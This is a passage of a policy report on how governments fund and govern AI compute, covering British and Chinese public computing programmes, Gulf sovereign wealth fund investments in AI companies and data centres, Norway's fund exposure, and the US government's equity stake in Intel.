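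None of this shows that a vendor has dictated a purchase, and Britain's varied purchases so far suggest that none has. Isambard-AI uses Nvidia chips, Cambridge's older Dawn uses Intel's, and Zenith uses AMD's. The roadmap explicitly aims for a range of suppliers. It also promises a public library of test programs drawn from real research, so that buyers can compare machines on the work they will do rather than on advertised peak speeds. Using several suppliers creates extra work, though, because much AI software relies on CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and engineers have to adapt and test it before it runs well on other chips.

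All of those vendors are American, so the purchases do little to reduce dependence on foreign chips. The British government wants capacity in Britain that it can direct to national priorities, and says it doesn't equate sovereignty with self-sufficiency. This is a reasonable defence against a sudden cut-off, since installed chips keep working, but not against a long embargo. The 2026 hardware plan goes a little further, reserving £400 million of the new supercomputer's budget for next-generation chips and committing £150 million of that in advance to novel chips from start-ups and British designers.

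China's 80% rule aims to end its dependence on foreign chips, but the rule's weakness is the quality of domestic ones. Liu Yunjie, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, admits in the Communist Party journal *Qiushi* that China is "still working our way up in advanced chips" and cannot copy the West's approach (translated in Ginger River's *China's Plan for a "High-Speed Rail" of Computing Power*). Washington had agreed to let Nvidia sell China its H200, about a generation behind its best chips, but shipments had not begun when Bloomberg reported the draft plan. Nine types of Chinese chip had passed a government security review in May, which opened the way to wider use.

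### Sites, power and water

The British government forecasts that the country will need at least 6 gigawatts of data centres suited to AI by 2030, three times the capacity of all its data centres in 2025. It wants each main Growth Zone to supply at least 500 megawatts by then. Public supercomputers need far less power. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and the rest of a site roughly doubles that, so Isambard-AI needs about 8 megawatts. The energy and water use of "national compute" therefore depends far more on the private data centres a government attracts than on the supercomputers it owns.

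The first Growth Zone, at Culham in Oxfordshire, is in a region that the Environment Agency classes as seriously short of water. Operators can remove heat cheaply by evaporating water. They can instead circulate the same water in a closed loop and cool it with fans or chillers, but that usually takes more electricity. The government says it will consider and minimise the effects on energy, water and other systems. It has given some detail on energy, with the roadmap proposing on-site low-carbon power, batteries and eventually small nuclear reactors, but very little on water.

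China has tried to solve the power problem by moving data centres. Since 2022, its "East Data, West Computing" project has directed work from the crowded east to western regions where land and electricity are cheaper, and the government has set up eight national hubs. Liu concedes that China needs to use more of the west's capacity and improve the network between east and west. Remote sites suit only some of the demand. Distance matters less for training than for inference, where users often need a quick response.

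Network faults also waste more capacity over long distances. Light takes about 10 milliseconds to travel 2,000 kilometres through fibre, so a sender waits about 20 milliseconds to learn whether its data arrived. A link running at 400 gigabits a second sends a gigabyte in that time. Networks divide data into small packets, and some systems resend everything that followed a lost packet, so one loss can mean resending up to a gigabyte. Liu writes that on traditional networks, losing more than 0.5% of packets halves the efficiency of transmission, and losing more than 1% almost stops it.

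He says that Chinese tests of large-model training across sites 2,000 kilometres apart reached 98% of the efficiency of a single site. However, he is the chief scientist of a laboratory that develops such networks, and a test can dedicate a link to one training job, which a busy national network cannot. A government plan of November 2026 nevertheless includes links of 400 and 800 gigabits a second between computing hubs and the areas that need them, according to Global Times' *China Unveils 2030 Roadmap for Next-generation Networks* (2026).

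### Who runs the machines

Universities run Britain's AIRR systems, which keeps the machines close to their users but can divide responsibility. For Sunrise, the energy department pays for the machine, the UK Atomic Energy Authority owns it and the University of Cambridge operates it. The government is also looking for private partners to design, build and possibly operate future systems. It says it would keep strategic control, but that would depend on the contracts, particularly on whether they let the state reassign the chips against the operator's wishes.

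Cohere used an award from the Canadian government to buy compute from a new data centre in Cambridge, Ontario, which CoreWeave, an American cloud company, was to build and run. The "sovereign" subsidy gave a Canadian developer compute in Canada, but a large part of it paid for the services of a company subject to American law. The government could have insisted on a Canadian operator, though it might then have waited longer for the compute.

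In India's model, private companies own and operate the machines. When a contract ends, the state keeps no hardware, but it also bears none of the loss as the chips become outdated, and it can move its subsidy to newer ones. The arrangement works well for giving researchers cheap access but badly for emergencies, unless the contracts give the government priority.

### Who gets the chips, and how busy they are

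The British government admits that it used to share out public compute slowly and to care more about keeping machines busy than about results. Its new policy for the AI Research Resource (AIRR) is "inclusivity, but not equality", meaning that anyone eligible may apply but large and ambitious projects get preference. One track is for general use and another is for scientific missions such as fusion and medical research. The AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for dangers, and Sovereign AI, the state fund for AI start-ups, each have a guaranteed share. The government also reserves the right to use the machines in a health or security crisis, so the AIRR already has the beginnings of a compute reserve.

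London Economics evaluated the AIRR's early operation for the government. As Salmon reports, it counted 414 projects from 43 universities and found enough capacity to meet demand. It also warned that demand was starting to strain capacity, particularly because Sovereign AI was giving compute to its start-ups. Guaranteed shares protect important users but leave less compute for everyone else, and this conflict gets worse as the machines fill up. India faced a similar choice. In April 2025, it granted 4,096 H100s, equal to more than a fifth of the chips in its pool that January, to Sarvam, a start-up that was to train an Indian language model.

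Most users told the evaluators that the benefits outweighed the effort of getting access, and about two-fifths said the AIRR had led to new innovations, products or services. A companion report for the government estimated a return of £6 for every £1 of public spending on AI compute. These results are encouraging but weak evidence, because users had little reason to criticise compute they received for free, and some of the projects would probably have gone ahead on rented chips.

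The opposite worry is that machines sit idle. In early 2025, Chinese business media reported that as much as 80% of the country's newly built AI capacity stood unused, though that figure was not a measurement. Chinese leaders seem to accept that there is a problem. On a visit to the computing hub at Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia in October 2026, Xi Jinping warned against disorderly expansion. The plan that followed in November calls for building clusters of more than 10,000 chips "in an orderly manner" and for a national platform to monitor and schedule computing resources. Scheduling can send work to idle chips, but it cannot make a badly built data centre useful or make software run on chips that do not support it.

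Any utilisation figure needs a definition. A cloud company may count a chip as used because a customer has rented it, even if it sits idle. Nvidia's standard monitoring tool reports the share of time a chip was running at least one task, so it can show 100% while the chip works far below its peak speed. A public centre usually reports the share of chip-hours it has assigned to jobs. A figure of 90% from a vendor and one from a supercomputer centre may therefore reflect very different amounts of useful work, and vendors have a commercial reason to choose a flattering measure. India's count of more than 38,000 GPUs covers only what suppliers have agreed to offer, not how much is used.

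A public machine should not be full all the time, because the idle time that auditors see as waste helps researchers start work sooner. In the simplest model of a queue, with one machine and jobs of random length arriving at random, the average wait is ρ/(1 − ρ) times the average job length, where ρ is the share of time the machine is busy. If jobs take a day on average, the wait is 4 days when the machine is busy 80% of the time and 19 days at 95%. A cluster that runs many small jobs at once has shorter waits, but they still grow steeply as it fills up.

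Forecasts of demand are even less reliable. Salmon reports that the consultants Technopolis, also working for the British government, estimated that British users now need 33 to 40 billion GPU-hours a year, measured in H100s, and will need 1.1 trillion by 2031. Even 33 billion would keep 3.8 million H100s running all year and draw about 5 gigawatts, more than twice the capacity of all Britain's data centres in 2025. Some British users rent chips abroad, but Technopolis also found that national programmes meet about 15% of the demand, and that share alone would need more than 550,000 H100s, about a hundred times the number of chips in Isambard-AI. Unless the hours count something unusual, the estimate is far too high. Technopolis notes that existing users of national facilities were probably overrepresented in its survey.

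### Replacement

In a July 2025 roadmap, the British government described a "cliff-edge" in which most public research systems would reach the end of their lives within 18 months. It had paid for machines as single projects, so nobody had set aside money to replace them. The roadmap promises regular replacement and funding over several years. These promises help only if later governments keep them, and the Starmer government, which published the roadmap, left office in 2026.

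Even a working supercomputer quickly falls behind newer machines. Between November 2025 and November 2026, Isambard-AI fell from 11th to 15th in the ranking of the world's supercomputers, and Dawn fell from 92nd to 117th. The UK government's AIRR page now lists Isambard-AI and Zenith as available, but not Dawn. Dawn opened in late 2023, so it seems to have been a flagship for less than three years. Since chips depreciate so fast, a government that cannot promise a second purchase should probably rent, as India does.

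### How much is enough?

Some governments never say what their compute is for. In *Datacenter Delusions* (2025), the policy analyst Anton Leicht argues that a country's needs depend on which of four thresholds it wants to cross.

The lowest threshold is enough compute for specialised inference that is too secret, too vital or too dependent on fast responses to run abroad, such as military intelligence, managing a power grid or controlling machines in a factory. The next is enough to run all of a country's inference, so that a foreign supplier could not cut its economy off from AI. A third is enough to train narrow models on confidential data, which may take more or less compute than running all inference. Frontier training is the hardest to reach. It needs skilled people as well as vast amounts of compute, and Leicht notes that nearly everyone who has tried to catch up with the leaders has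 failed. A country could also export compute, but he thinks it would need about 5% of the world's supply to have the influence of an oil power.

Each aim needs different chips and buildings. Military inference needs a data centre that can withstand spying and sabotage, while inference for ordinary businesses needs cheap power and can use older chips. Leicht found that most of the mid-sized powers' projects were on course to reach 100,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents, with few security measures, few plans for ambitious training and no prominent estimate of domestic demand for inference. He thinks these countries risk buying machines that serve no strategic purpose and cannot compete on price with cheaper producers.

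Governments probably need less compute for security than one would guess from these programmes' budgets. Thirty-five H100s can hold the weights of a model as large as Kimi K3. If a working copy takes 50, a machine the size of Isambard-AI could run about a hundred copies, each serving many people at once. That may be enough for a good deal of intelligence and emergency work, though not for controlling every factory. A country that already has such a machine lacks the security and the right to take it over more than it lacks chips. Canada is unusual in planning a small secure facility that can serve national security research.

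Running all domestic inference would take far more compute than public programmes provide. The British government forecasts that the country will need gigawatts, while the AIRR of 2030 would draw perhaps 150 megawatts, even if its chips were no more efficient than the H100. No public budget of the British or Canadian size can close that gap, so running all inference domestically depends on private investment. Leicht doubts that many countries should want to do so anyway, because they would pay more for inference and still have to import new chips and models.

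One objection is that governments cannot wait until they know what they need, because grid connections and buildings take years, demand is hard to forecast, and a country that starts only in a crisis will start too late. Leicht replies that only countries with paying customers or lasting political support gain this "option value" from building early. Without either, he argues, the first data centres stand half empty and voters refuse to pay for more. He concedes that building first and choosing a strategy later may sometimes be necessary.

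His answer is convincing for chips, which lose value while a government decides what to use them for, but less convincing for sites. A government unsure of its aims can reasonably secure land, grid connections and planning permission now and spend most of its chip budget later.

Leicht's thresholds also leave out ordinary research. The AIRR's 414 university projects do not make Britain independent of anyone, but a government can have good reason to buy compute for science, as it does telescopes, even if it never crosses any of the thresholds. Such a purchase should be judged by the science it produces for the money, compared with renting the same chips from a cloud company. Britain's evaluations have not yet settled whether buying is better value.

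## How sovereign wealth funds turn oil income and reserves into AI assets

Britain and Canada pay for public compute from budgets that the next government can cut. Abu Dhabi and Saudi Arabia can also draw on the oil money in their sovereign wealth funds, which buy shares in AI companies abroad and build data centres at home. State-owned investors put $66 billion into AI and digital businesses in 2025, according to Global SWF data reported in Gulf News' *Sovereign wealth funds pour $66 billion into AI*. That is less than half a percent of the record $15 trillion that sovereign funds held.

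### What the funds are for

Governments set up sovereign wealth funds to save, to steady their budgets or to develop the home economy, and many funds do more than one of these.

Saving oil income replaces a resource that runs out with assets that keep earning. Norway has the largest sovereign wealth fund, which held 22 trillion kroner (about €2 trillion) at the end of September 2026, according to Kommersant's *Суверенный инвестфонд Норвегии понес квартальный убыток €26,5 млрд* (2026). Norwegian governments aim to spend about 3% of the fund a year, or 660 billion kroner at that size, which is roughly what they expect it to earn after inflation. If they are right about returns, the income will continue after the last oil field closes.

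A stabilisation fund takes in money when oil prices are high and pays it out when they are low, so the government can keep paying teachers through a slump. It needs assets it can sell quickly at a predictable price, such as short-term government bonds. A development fund invests at home in industries that the government hopes will outlast oil. Bain's *The Future of Sovereign Wealth Funds* finds that about half of the 20 largest funds have a stated commitment to their home economies, but that only a third of sovereign fund money is in local assets or development programmes.

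AI investments serve some of these aims better than others. Shares in an AI company can be good savings if the fund buys them at a sensible price, but they are nearly useless for steadying a budget because unlisted shares can take months to sell. Data centres can help develop an economy by attracting technology firms and giving local businesses cheap computing. But the chips inside them are poor savings because they lose value quickly. To preserve its capital, the owner has to earn about a third of the chips' price in rent in the first year, after paying for electricity and staff.

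### Buying abroad

Abu Dhabi does much of its AI buying through the investment company MGX. Mubadala, a sovereign fund worth about $385 billion, founded MGX in 2024 with the Emirati AI firm G42. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, chairs MGX and controls G42.

On 1 July 2026, MGX announced a $49 billion fund for AI investments (Ya Libnan, *UAE’s MGX raises one of the biggest AI funds ever*, 2026). Emirati oil income supplied only part of the money. The Next Web's *MGX raises a $50bn AI fund and is already spending it* reports that this was the first time Abu Dhabi relied on outside investors to raise such a fund, and that they included other sovereign funds in the region and global pension funds. Some investors came from North America, Asia and Europe (Nagraj, *Abu Dhabi's AI investment firm MGX raises $49bn for new fund*, 2026).

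Investors in a private fund usually promise a sum and pay it in as the manager finds things to buy, so the fund spends its money gradually. MGX plans to spend up to $10 billion a year, and at that rate $49 billion would last about five years.

MGX took part in four very large funding rounds in 2026. It joined xAI's $20 billion round in January and Anthropic's $65 billion round in May, and it co-led Anthropic's $30 billion round in February and OpenAI's $122 billion round in March. The rounds raised $237 billion in total, nearly five times the size of MGX's fund, so MGX can have supplied only a small part of the money. News reports often mention a Gulf investor alongside the size of the whole round, which makes the investor's stake look much larger than it is.

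MGX also invests in data centres. It has partnered with BlackRock, Microsoft and Nvidia on a $30 billion infrastructure vehicle, and it has explored buying DayOne, a Singapore company with data centres across South-East Asia, Japan and Finland.

Early Gulf buyers have made paper gains. Alpha Dhabi, a listed company in Abu Dhabi, committed 9.2 billion dirhams in 2022 to a fund that holds shares in SpaceX, Anthropic, OpenAI and the chip designer Cerebras. EnterpriseAM's *Alpha Dhabi recycles its SpaceX and Anthropic gains* (2026) reports that the stake was worth 14.3 billion dirhams in June 2026, up 55%, not counting any cash the fund had already paid out. Such gains depend on prices that few buyers have tested. By late October, ahead of Anthropic's planned mid-November listing, investors had cut their estimates of its value from $2 trillion to about $1.5 trillion. That month, MGX's board discussed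 selling some holdings to return cash to its investors early, according to WAM's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX’s third board meeting of 2026* (2026).

Some Gulf funds are less keen on AI than others. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, the head of Qatar's sovereign fund said he worried about "short-term heat" in AI and would be more selective, while Mubadala's chief said his fund had "a lot of conviction", as Semafor's *AI dominates Gulf deals in Davos* (2026) reports. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund (PIF) has shifted its focus to domestic investment. Its governor said in 2024 that it would reduce its international investments, and by the third quarter of 2025 the value of its US shareholdings had fallen to its lowest since 2021, according to Bloomberg's *Saudi PIF's US Stock Holdings Decline to 2021 Low* (2025).

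### Building at home

PIF created HUMAIN in May 2025 to run data centres, sell cloud services and build Arabic-language models. On 1 November 2026, the state oil company Aramco completed its purchase of a 49% stake, leaving PIF with 51%. Aramco is paying about $2.6 billion in cash into HUMAIN during 2026 and transferring its own AI and computing assets, according to Entrepreneur Middle East's *PIF and Aramco Complete HUMAIN Deal to Expand Saudi Arabia's AI Capabilities*. The deal turns oil income directly into AI capital. Aramco also plans to use HUMAIN's services in its oil, gas and chemicals businesses, so some of HUMAIN's first revenue may also come from oil.

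Aramco's cash will cover only a small part of the 3 gigawatts of data centres that HUMAIN wants by 2030. *UAE, Saudi Arabia to add up to 3GW of data centre power* (Khaleej Times, 2026) cites an average building cost in Saudi Arabia of $13 million a megawatt. At that price, 3 gigawatts would cost $39 billion, fifteen times what Aramco is paying in, and the estimate probably leaves out the chips.

HUMAIN therefore hopes to borrow against contracts in which customers agree to rent capacity for several years, and to repay lenders from the rent. This limits how much oil money the state has to put in, but it works only if the contracts bind the customers. The cloud company Nebius has agreed to take up to 50 megawatts at a site on the Red Sea from late 2027, but EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026) calls the agreement a preliminary framework. Hancock's *Saudi AI giant races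 to fund data center expansion* (2026) reports that PIF has told its companies to rely less on state money and that HUMAIN aims to list its shares in Riyadh and New York by 2029. A consultant quoted in the article points out that public investors would then be buying during construction, before most of the money has been spent.

The state is also lending to HUMAIN. Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* describes two loans from the National Infrastructure Fund. One provides up to 1.4 billion riyals ($373 million) for substations and grid connections that could eventually serve a gigawatt of computing. The other provides up to 1.1 billion riyals ($293 million) for about 25 megawatts of GPUs. HUMAIN's latest Nvidia order fits about 6,000 GPUs into 14 megawatts, so 25 megawatts would hold nearly 11,000 similar chips. The loan would then cover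 roughly $27,000 per chip, about half of Epoch AI's per-chip estimate for a complete Blackwell cluster.

The UAE's main project is a planned 5-gigawatt campus that the Emirati and American presidents unveiled in May 2025 (U.S. Department of Commerce, *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1*, 2025). G42 is building the first gigawatt, Stargate UAE, in Abu Dhabi for OpenAI and Oracle to operate. Builders had nearly finished the first 200 megawatts by October 2026, according to El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial*. The other 4 gigawatts are only planned, and officials may spread them across several sites because of Iranian attacks on Gulf data centres.

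The first gigawatt costs $30 billion, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. Hancock (2026), in *The Gulf states are betting big on AI*, gives the same figure for the entire 5-gigawatt campus. That cannot be right, because at the $11 million per megawatt that Khaleej Times reports for the UAE, the campus would cost $55 billion, excluding chips.

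Some of the UAE's investment is in power plants, which will outlast the chips. Running at full load, Stargate's first gigawatt would use almost three times as much electricity as all the country's data centres did in 2025, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026). State-backed companies have arranged $6.1 billion for solar panels and batteries that should deliver a gigawatt around the clock from 2027, and $980 million for a gas-fired plant of the same size to supply data centres. If demand for AI disappoints, those plants can power homes and factories instead, which makes them a safer way for the government to save oil wealth than buying chips.

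### Promised money and committed money

The table compares the largest figures for each programme with the firmest ones.

| | Announced | Firmer | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGX's assets | Over $100 billion | $49 billion raised, to spend over several years | The Next Web, Ya Libnan |
| HUMAIN's data centres | 3 gigawatts by 2030 | A 250-megawatt building contract under way, and 100 megawatts under construction with a partner | EnterpriseAM |
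| HUMAIN's state loans | $1.2 billion, non-binding | Up to $667 million signed | Arab News |
| UAE campus | 5 gigawatts | 1 gigawatt under construction | The National, The Straits Times |

The gap between plans and scheduled deliveries is widest for HUMAIN's chips. In January 2026, Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN secures $1.2 billion AI infrastructure financing* (2026) listed a plan to deploy up to 600,000 Nvidia GPUs over three years. By October, HUMAIN had a schedule for about 27,000, with the first 6,000, or 1% of the planned maximum, due by the end of the year. Most of the second delivery goes to one unnamed American client. Projects often start small, and HUMAIN may still order the rest.

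The credit-rating agency S&P expects the UAE and Saudi Arabia together to add 2 to 3 gigawatts of capacity by 2030, Khaleej Times reports, with most of the Saudi capacity arriving late in the decade. HUMAIN's target would account for all of that.

The Gulf states' promises to invest in the United States are even harder to check. Abu Dhabi has pledged $1.4 trillion, Saudi Arabia up to $1 trillion and Qatar $500 billion, according to The Standard's *US draws bulk of state owned investment in 2025*. Even spread over ten years, the pledges would come to $290 billion a year. State investors across the Middle East and North Africa spent about half that rate worldwide in the first nine months of 2026, a total of $102 billion, according to Khaleej Times' *Global sovereign wealth funds invest $29.4 billion in 114 deals* (2026). The pledges may include purchases by ordinary companies, but they are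 a very poor guide to what the funds will invest in AI.

### Whether capital buys chips, board seats or influence

The UAE comes closest to having bought access to chips. Reuters reported that it agreed to invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States and cut AI ties with China in return for Nvidia chips and other American technology. Investment alone might therefore not have been enough.

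The access the UAE gained from the deal is also temporary, because its exemption from individual American chip licences lasts only until about April 2027. G42 has held preliminary talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, and Mohammed Soliman of the consultancy McLarty Associates told Hancock that this could help it stay inside the American system. If he is right, a sale would help keep the country's leading AI company supplied with chips but give American companies control of it, which would defeat much of the purpose of sovereign AI.

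Gulf funds seem to have gained very little formal power inside AI companies by investing in them. Anthropic raised $65 billion at a $965 billion valuation, and OpenAI most recently raised $122 billion at an $852 billion valuation. If those valuations include the new money, all the investors in each round together bought about 7% of Anthropic and 14% of OpenAI, and MGX bought only a fraction of that. Even a large shareholder would have had limited control, because when MGX invested, an independent trust could choose a majority of Anthropic's directors and a non-profit foundation appointed OpenAI's board.

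HUMAIN has a similar problem at xAI. It invested $3 billion early in 2026 and called itself a "significant" minority shareholder. xAI then merged with SpaceX, which expected to list at a valuation of $1.77 trillion. Even if HUMAIN's stake had tripled in value by then, it would have been about half a percent of the combined company.

Investors can influence a company without having votes. In a July 2025 message to staff obtained by *Wired*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worried that the prospect of Gulf money in later rounds would give the investors some soft power and make their other requests harder to refuse. His concern was reasonable, because a company that needs tens of billions of dollars every few months has to keep its investors willing. But he was making a prediction, and the share prices of 2026 suggest that AI companies had many other willing investors, which would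 reduce any one fund's leverage.

The influence is more visible in where companies do business. HUMAIN is planning a venture fund of $10 billion or more, and its chief executive, Tareq Amin, has said it will back only companies that commit to using Saudi data centres for part of their computing or to employing people in the country. HUMAIN also has a framework agreement with xAI to build a data centre of at least 500 megawatts. Start-ups may well accept such terms because they can move some of their computing at little expense. A development fund may gain more from a company that uses its country's data centres than from a seat on that company's board.

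On 2 November 2026, Abu Dhabi's state oil company, ADNOC, announced a partnership with OpenAI and G42 to plan drilling, transport and trading with OpenAI's software, according to UA.News' *Od ropy naftowej po sztuczną inteligencję* (2026). This makes Abu Dhabi a customer of OpenAI as well as its investor and landlord. These ties give the emirate some bargaining power but also make it more dependent on one American company.

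Mubadala's stake in GlobalFoundries, an American chip manufacturer, gives it real control. Abu Dhabi formed the company in 2009 from the factories of the chip designer AMD, and Mubadala still owned about four-fifths of the shares in 2025, enough to choose the directors. However, in 2018 GlobalFoundries stopped trying to match the most advanced factories, so it cannot supply the processors Abu Dhabi wants most, Nvidia's leading AI chips, which Taiwan's TSMC makes.

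### Norway's fund and the November losses

Norway's fund could not have made the GlobalFoundries investment. It buys only foreign assets, so it does not directly develop the Norwegian economy, and it may not hold more than 10% of a listed company's voting shares. It spreads its money over thousands of companies, mostly in proportion to their size, rather than trying to predict which AI companies will do best. At the end of September 2026, it had 72.1% of its money in shares and 25.8% in bonds.

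Norway's fund holds shares in many companies, which protects it from a single company's failure. If a company's shares fall by 20%, a fund with 5% of its money there loses 1%, while a fund with 0.1% there loses 0.02%. But a broad fund still loses money when all AI shares fall together, because the biggest technology companies make up a large part of any world share index. Norway's fund also buys no insurance against a crash. Karin Thorburn, who served on a Norwegian government panel about risks to the fund, told DW that the government was wise not to bet on falling markets, because it would be wrong half the time. Javier Capapé, a specialist in sovereign funds, called Norway "unusually exposed" because about 70% of the fund is in shares.

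AI shares fell in the first week of November 2026. Global SWF estimated that sovereign and public pension investors had about $335.5 billion of AI-related holdings, and that their listed holdings lost $22.8 billion between 3 and 6 November. That loss is nearly 7% of the total. If the total includes stakes in private companies, which are not repriced daily, the listed holdings fell by a larger percentage.

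The $335.5 billion seems to reflect a narrow definition of AI holdings. Global SWF earlier estimated, according to WKZO, that sovereign and pension funds held about $2.2 trillion of shares in seven large American technology companies that are heavily involved in AI, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet. Funds that never decided to invest in AI may therefore have more money in it than funds that announce AI deals.

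Norway's fund has warned that it could lose up to 35% of its value if an AI bubble collapsed, according to AllMind AI's *Norway’s Wealth Fund Warns of AI Bubble and Geopolitical Risks*. On $2.1 trillion that is about $735 billion, some 32 times what all the state investors in Global SWF's count lost during that week in November. Norway could absorb such a loss better than most countries, since its government draws only a small share of the fund each year and can wait for prices to recover.

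### Exchanging one volatile sector for another

Oil states usually justify AI investment as diversification, while sceptics reply that it exchanges one volatile industry for another. Both can be right, depending on how much of its wealth a state moves into AI and whether the two industries rise and fall together.

Suppose that a state holds a share w of its wealth in oil and the rest in AI. If σₒ and σₐ are the volatilities of the two (the typical size of their yearly swings) and ρ is the correlation between them, the volatility σ of the whole follows from

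σ² = w²σₒ² + (1 − w)²σₐ² + 2w(1 − w)ρσₒσₐ

As an illustration, if oil and AI assets each had a volatility of 35%, a state that split its wealth equally between them would face a volatility of about 25% if their returns were uncorrelated, and about 30% if the correlation were 0.5. A state whose wealth is mostly oil can therefore reduce its risk by buying AI assets even if they are just as volatile, but not by replacing all its oil wealth with them.

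Some evidence suggests that oil and AI do not move together. In the third quarter of 2026, energy companies were the best performers in Norway's portfolio, while its shares as a whole returned almost nothing. But one quarter is weak evidence, and the correlation could rise in a crisis, since a world recession would cut demand for both oil and computing.

The Gulf states also face risks that the formula understates. If demand for AI falls, Abu Dhabi could lose simultaneously on its OpenAI shares, the cluster that OpenAI is to operate and the value of G42. A regional war can damage both its oil exports and its data centres. MGX's foreign shares are outside the region, so buying abroad diversifies an oil state better than building at home. Norway diversifies better still, because it holds shares in banks, food producers and drug companies as well as technology companies.

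Invest in Spain's *Sovereign Wealth Funds 2026* (2026) finds that funds are selling mature property, utilities and older private holdings partly to finance AI, power grids and data centres. Selling an electricity network to buy shares in a data-centre company replaces steady income with uncertain growth, even though both businesses depend on electricity. Investing more in one region can add to a fund's concentration. Singapore's GIC, which manages the country's reserves rather than oil income, raised its share of assets in the Americas from 44% to 53% in the two years to March 2026. *Concentration and Convergence* (2026), a review by the funds' international forum, IFSWF, does not say whether GIC chose this shift or whether rising American share prices caused most of the increase.

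Private assets are also hard to sell. According to the CFA Institute, they grew from an average of about 25% of sovereign funds' portfolios in 2020 to nearly 30% at the end of 2025. A government that needs cash when oil is cheap may be able to sell its bonds but find no buyer for its stake in an AI start-up, except at a steep discount. The risk is manageable if the state keeps a separate fund of liquid assets for its budget, but serious if it counts the AI stakes as part of its reserves.

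Diversification is therefore a good argument for a moderate stake in AI, held mostly abroad and alongside other industries. Going further has to be justified by development or international standing, as some governments argue. Emirati officials believe that AI will keep the country influential after demand for oil has gone, according to VCCircle's *Abu Dhabi's Mubadala overtakes Saudi Arabia's PIF*. Standing is a legitimate aim, but a fund's returns can't measure it.

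### The Santiago Principles

No treaty governs these investments. The closest substitute is the Santiago Principles, 24 voluntary standards that governments and their funds agreed on in 2008 with help from the International Monetary Fund. The agreement followed fears among politicians in the United States and Europe that foreign states would buy companies for political reasons.

Under the principles, a fund should publish its purpose, the source of its money and the rules for withdrawals. The government should set the goals and leave individual investments to the managers. A fund should invest on economic and financial grounds and disclose any other motives. It should not use privileged information or improper government influence to compete with private investors, and it should explain in general terms how it votes as a shareholder.

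Norway and the UAE belonged to the group that wrote the Santiago Principles, and Saudi Arabia took part as an observer. The International Forum of Sovereign Wealth Funds (IFSWF) now promotes the principles, but its members assess themselves, and nobody can punish a fund that falls short. Norway's fund goes well beyond the minimum by publishing each of its shareholdings and how it voted. MGX's main announcements do not give the size of its stakes in OpenAI or Anthropic, and its chairman is also the UAE's national security adviser, which makes it hard to verify that its managers are separate from the government. MGX now also manages money for outsiders, so it is unclear how far rules written for a state's own funds should apply to it.

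A fund can have strategic aims without breaking the principles. HUMAIN's condition that start-ups use Saudi data centres is a development aim, and Amin stated it in public. Such aims are becoming more common. Capapé told Reuters that non-market factors now matter more than at any time since the end of the Cold War. A fund could follow all 24 principles and still buy as many chips and AI shares as it could afford, because none limits how much a state may own.

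## How governments take shares in AI and chip companies

Gulf states buy AI shares with oil money. The US government borrows every year, but since January 2025 it has announced dozens of deals for shares in private companies, or for rights to buy shares later. In the largest deal, it acquired 9.9% of Intel, an American chipmaker that had fallen far behind Nvidia in AI. It paid with grants it had already promised to Intel. Since then, politicians and AI companies have discussed whether the public should also own part of OpenAI, Anthropic or Nvidia.

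### How the government bought 9.9% of Intel

The money came from the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law under which the government pays companies to make chips in the United States. In November 2024, the Biden administration awarded Intel up to $7.865 billion for new factories and agreed to pay it as Intel finished buildings or reached production targets. A second programme, Secure Enclave, offered Intel about $3.2 billion more to make chips for the government. Intel had received about $2.2 billion by March 2025, when the Trump administration held back the rest to renegotiate the terms.

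On 7 August 2025, Trump called on Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his business ties to China. The two men met four days later, and on 18 August the Commerce Department offered to release Intel's chip funding in exchange for shares, according to Kasanmascheff's *How Trump Used Chip Funding to Secure a U.S. Stake in Intel*. Intel signed the agreement on 22 August.

The government agreed to pay $8.87 billion for 433.3 million new shares, an average of $20.47 each. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), its notice of the deal to investors, divides the purchase into two parts. The government bought 274.6 million shares at closing with a $5.695 billion factory grant it had not yet paid out. Intel placed the other 158.7 million in escrow, a holding account, and releases them as the government pays it for Secure Enclave work. If the programme ends with shares left in escrow, the Commerce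 Department receives half of them for nothing and Intel cancels the rest.

The United States paid for its Intel shares with money it had already set aside for the company, though Trump announced that it "paid nothing for these Shares", which he valued at about $11 billion. The government also gave up some of its rights under the old grant. When the deal closed on 27 August, the Commerce Department dropped the remaining project milestones and its claim to part of the cash from unusually profitable factories, according to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) for that date. Intel still may not spend the grants on dividends or buying back its own shares, and limits on expanding in certain foreign countries still apply.

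The stake's cost to taxpayers depends on whether Intel would have met its milestones without the deal. If so, the government got the shares for money it would have paid anyway. But Intel had delayed its Ohio factory and planned layoffs in Oregon and Arizona. If it would have missed the milestones, the government paid as much as $5.7 billion that it could have kept.

The Commerce Department has no seat on Intel's board and no special right to information, and it normally has to vote as the board recommends. It can vote freely on a few matters, including any proposal that would seriously damage Intel's relationship with the government. The department could not sell any shares for a year and can now sell only through offerings to a wide range of investors.

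The agreement also gives the government some influence over Intel's structure. The Commerce Department holds a warrant, which is a right to buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each. It can use the warrant only if Intel's ownership of its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies, falls below 51% within five years. At Intel's closing price of $65.76 on 30 October 2026, the warrant would be worth about $11 billion, before allowing for the effect of the new shares on the price. Other shareholders would bear that cost, so Intel has a strong reason to keep its factories even though the government, its largest shareholder, has promised to be passive.

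Intel's directors may have had little choice about giving the US government a 10% stake in the company. Primack (2026), in *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder*, quotes board papers that became public through a shareholder's lawsuit. According to the papers, a Commerce Department lawyer told Intel's finance chief not to think of the talks as a negotiation and warned that "rejection will have consequences". The shareholder, Richard Paisner, alleges that the directors gave in to extortion. Intel's lawyers respond that some negotiation took place and that the deal made the remaining grants available at once, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Why did Intel give the US government a 10% stake?*, which summarises reporting by *Wired*. The papers are Intel's own record of the conversation, and the full meeting notes remain sealed. Stan (2026) reports in *‘Rejection will have consequences’*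 that a judge is due to hear the case on 10 December 2026.

### What the Intel stake is worth

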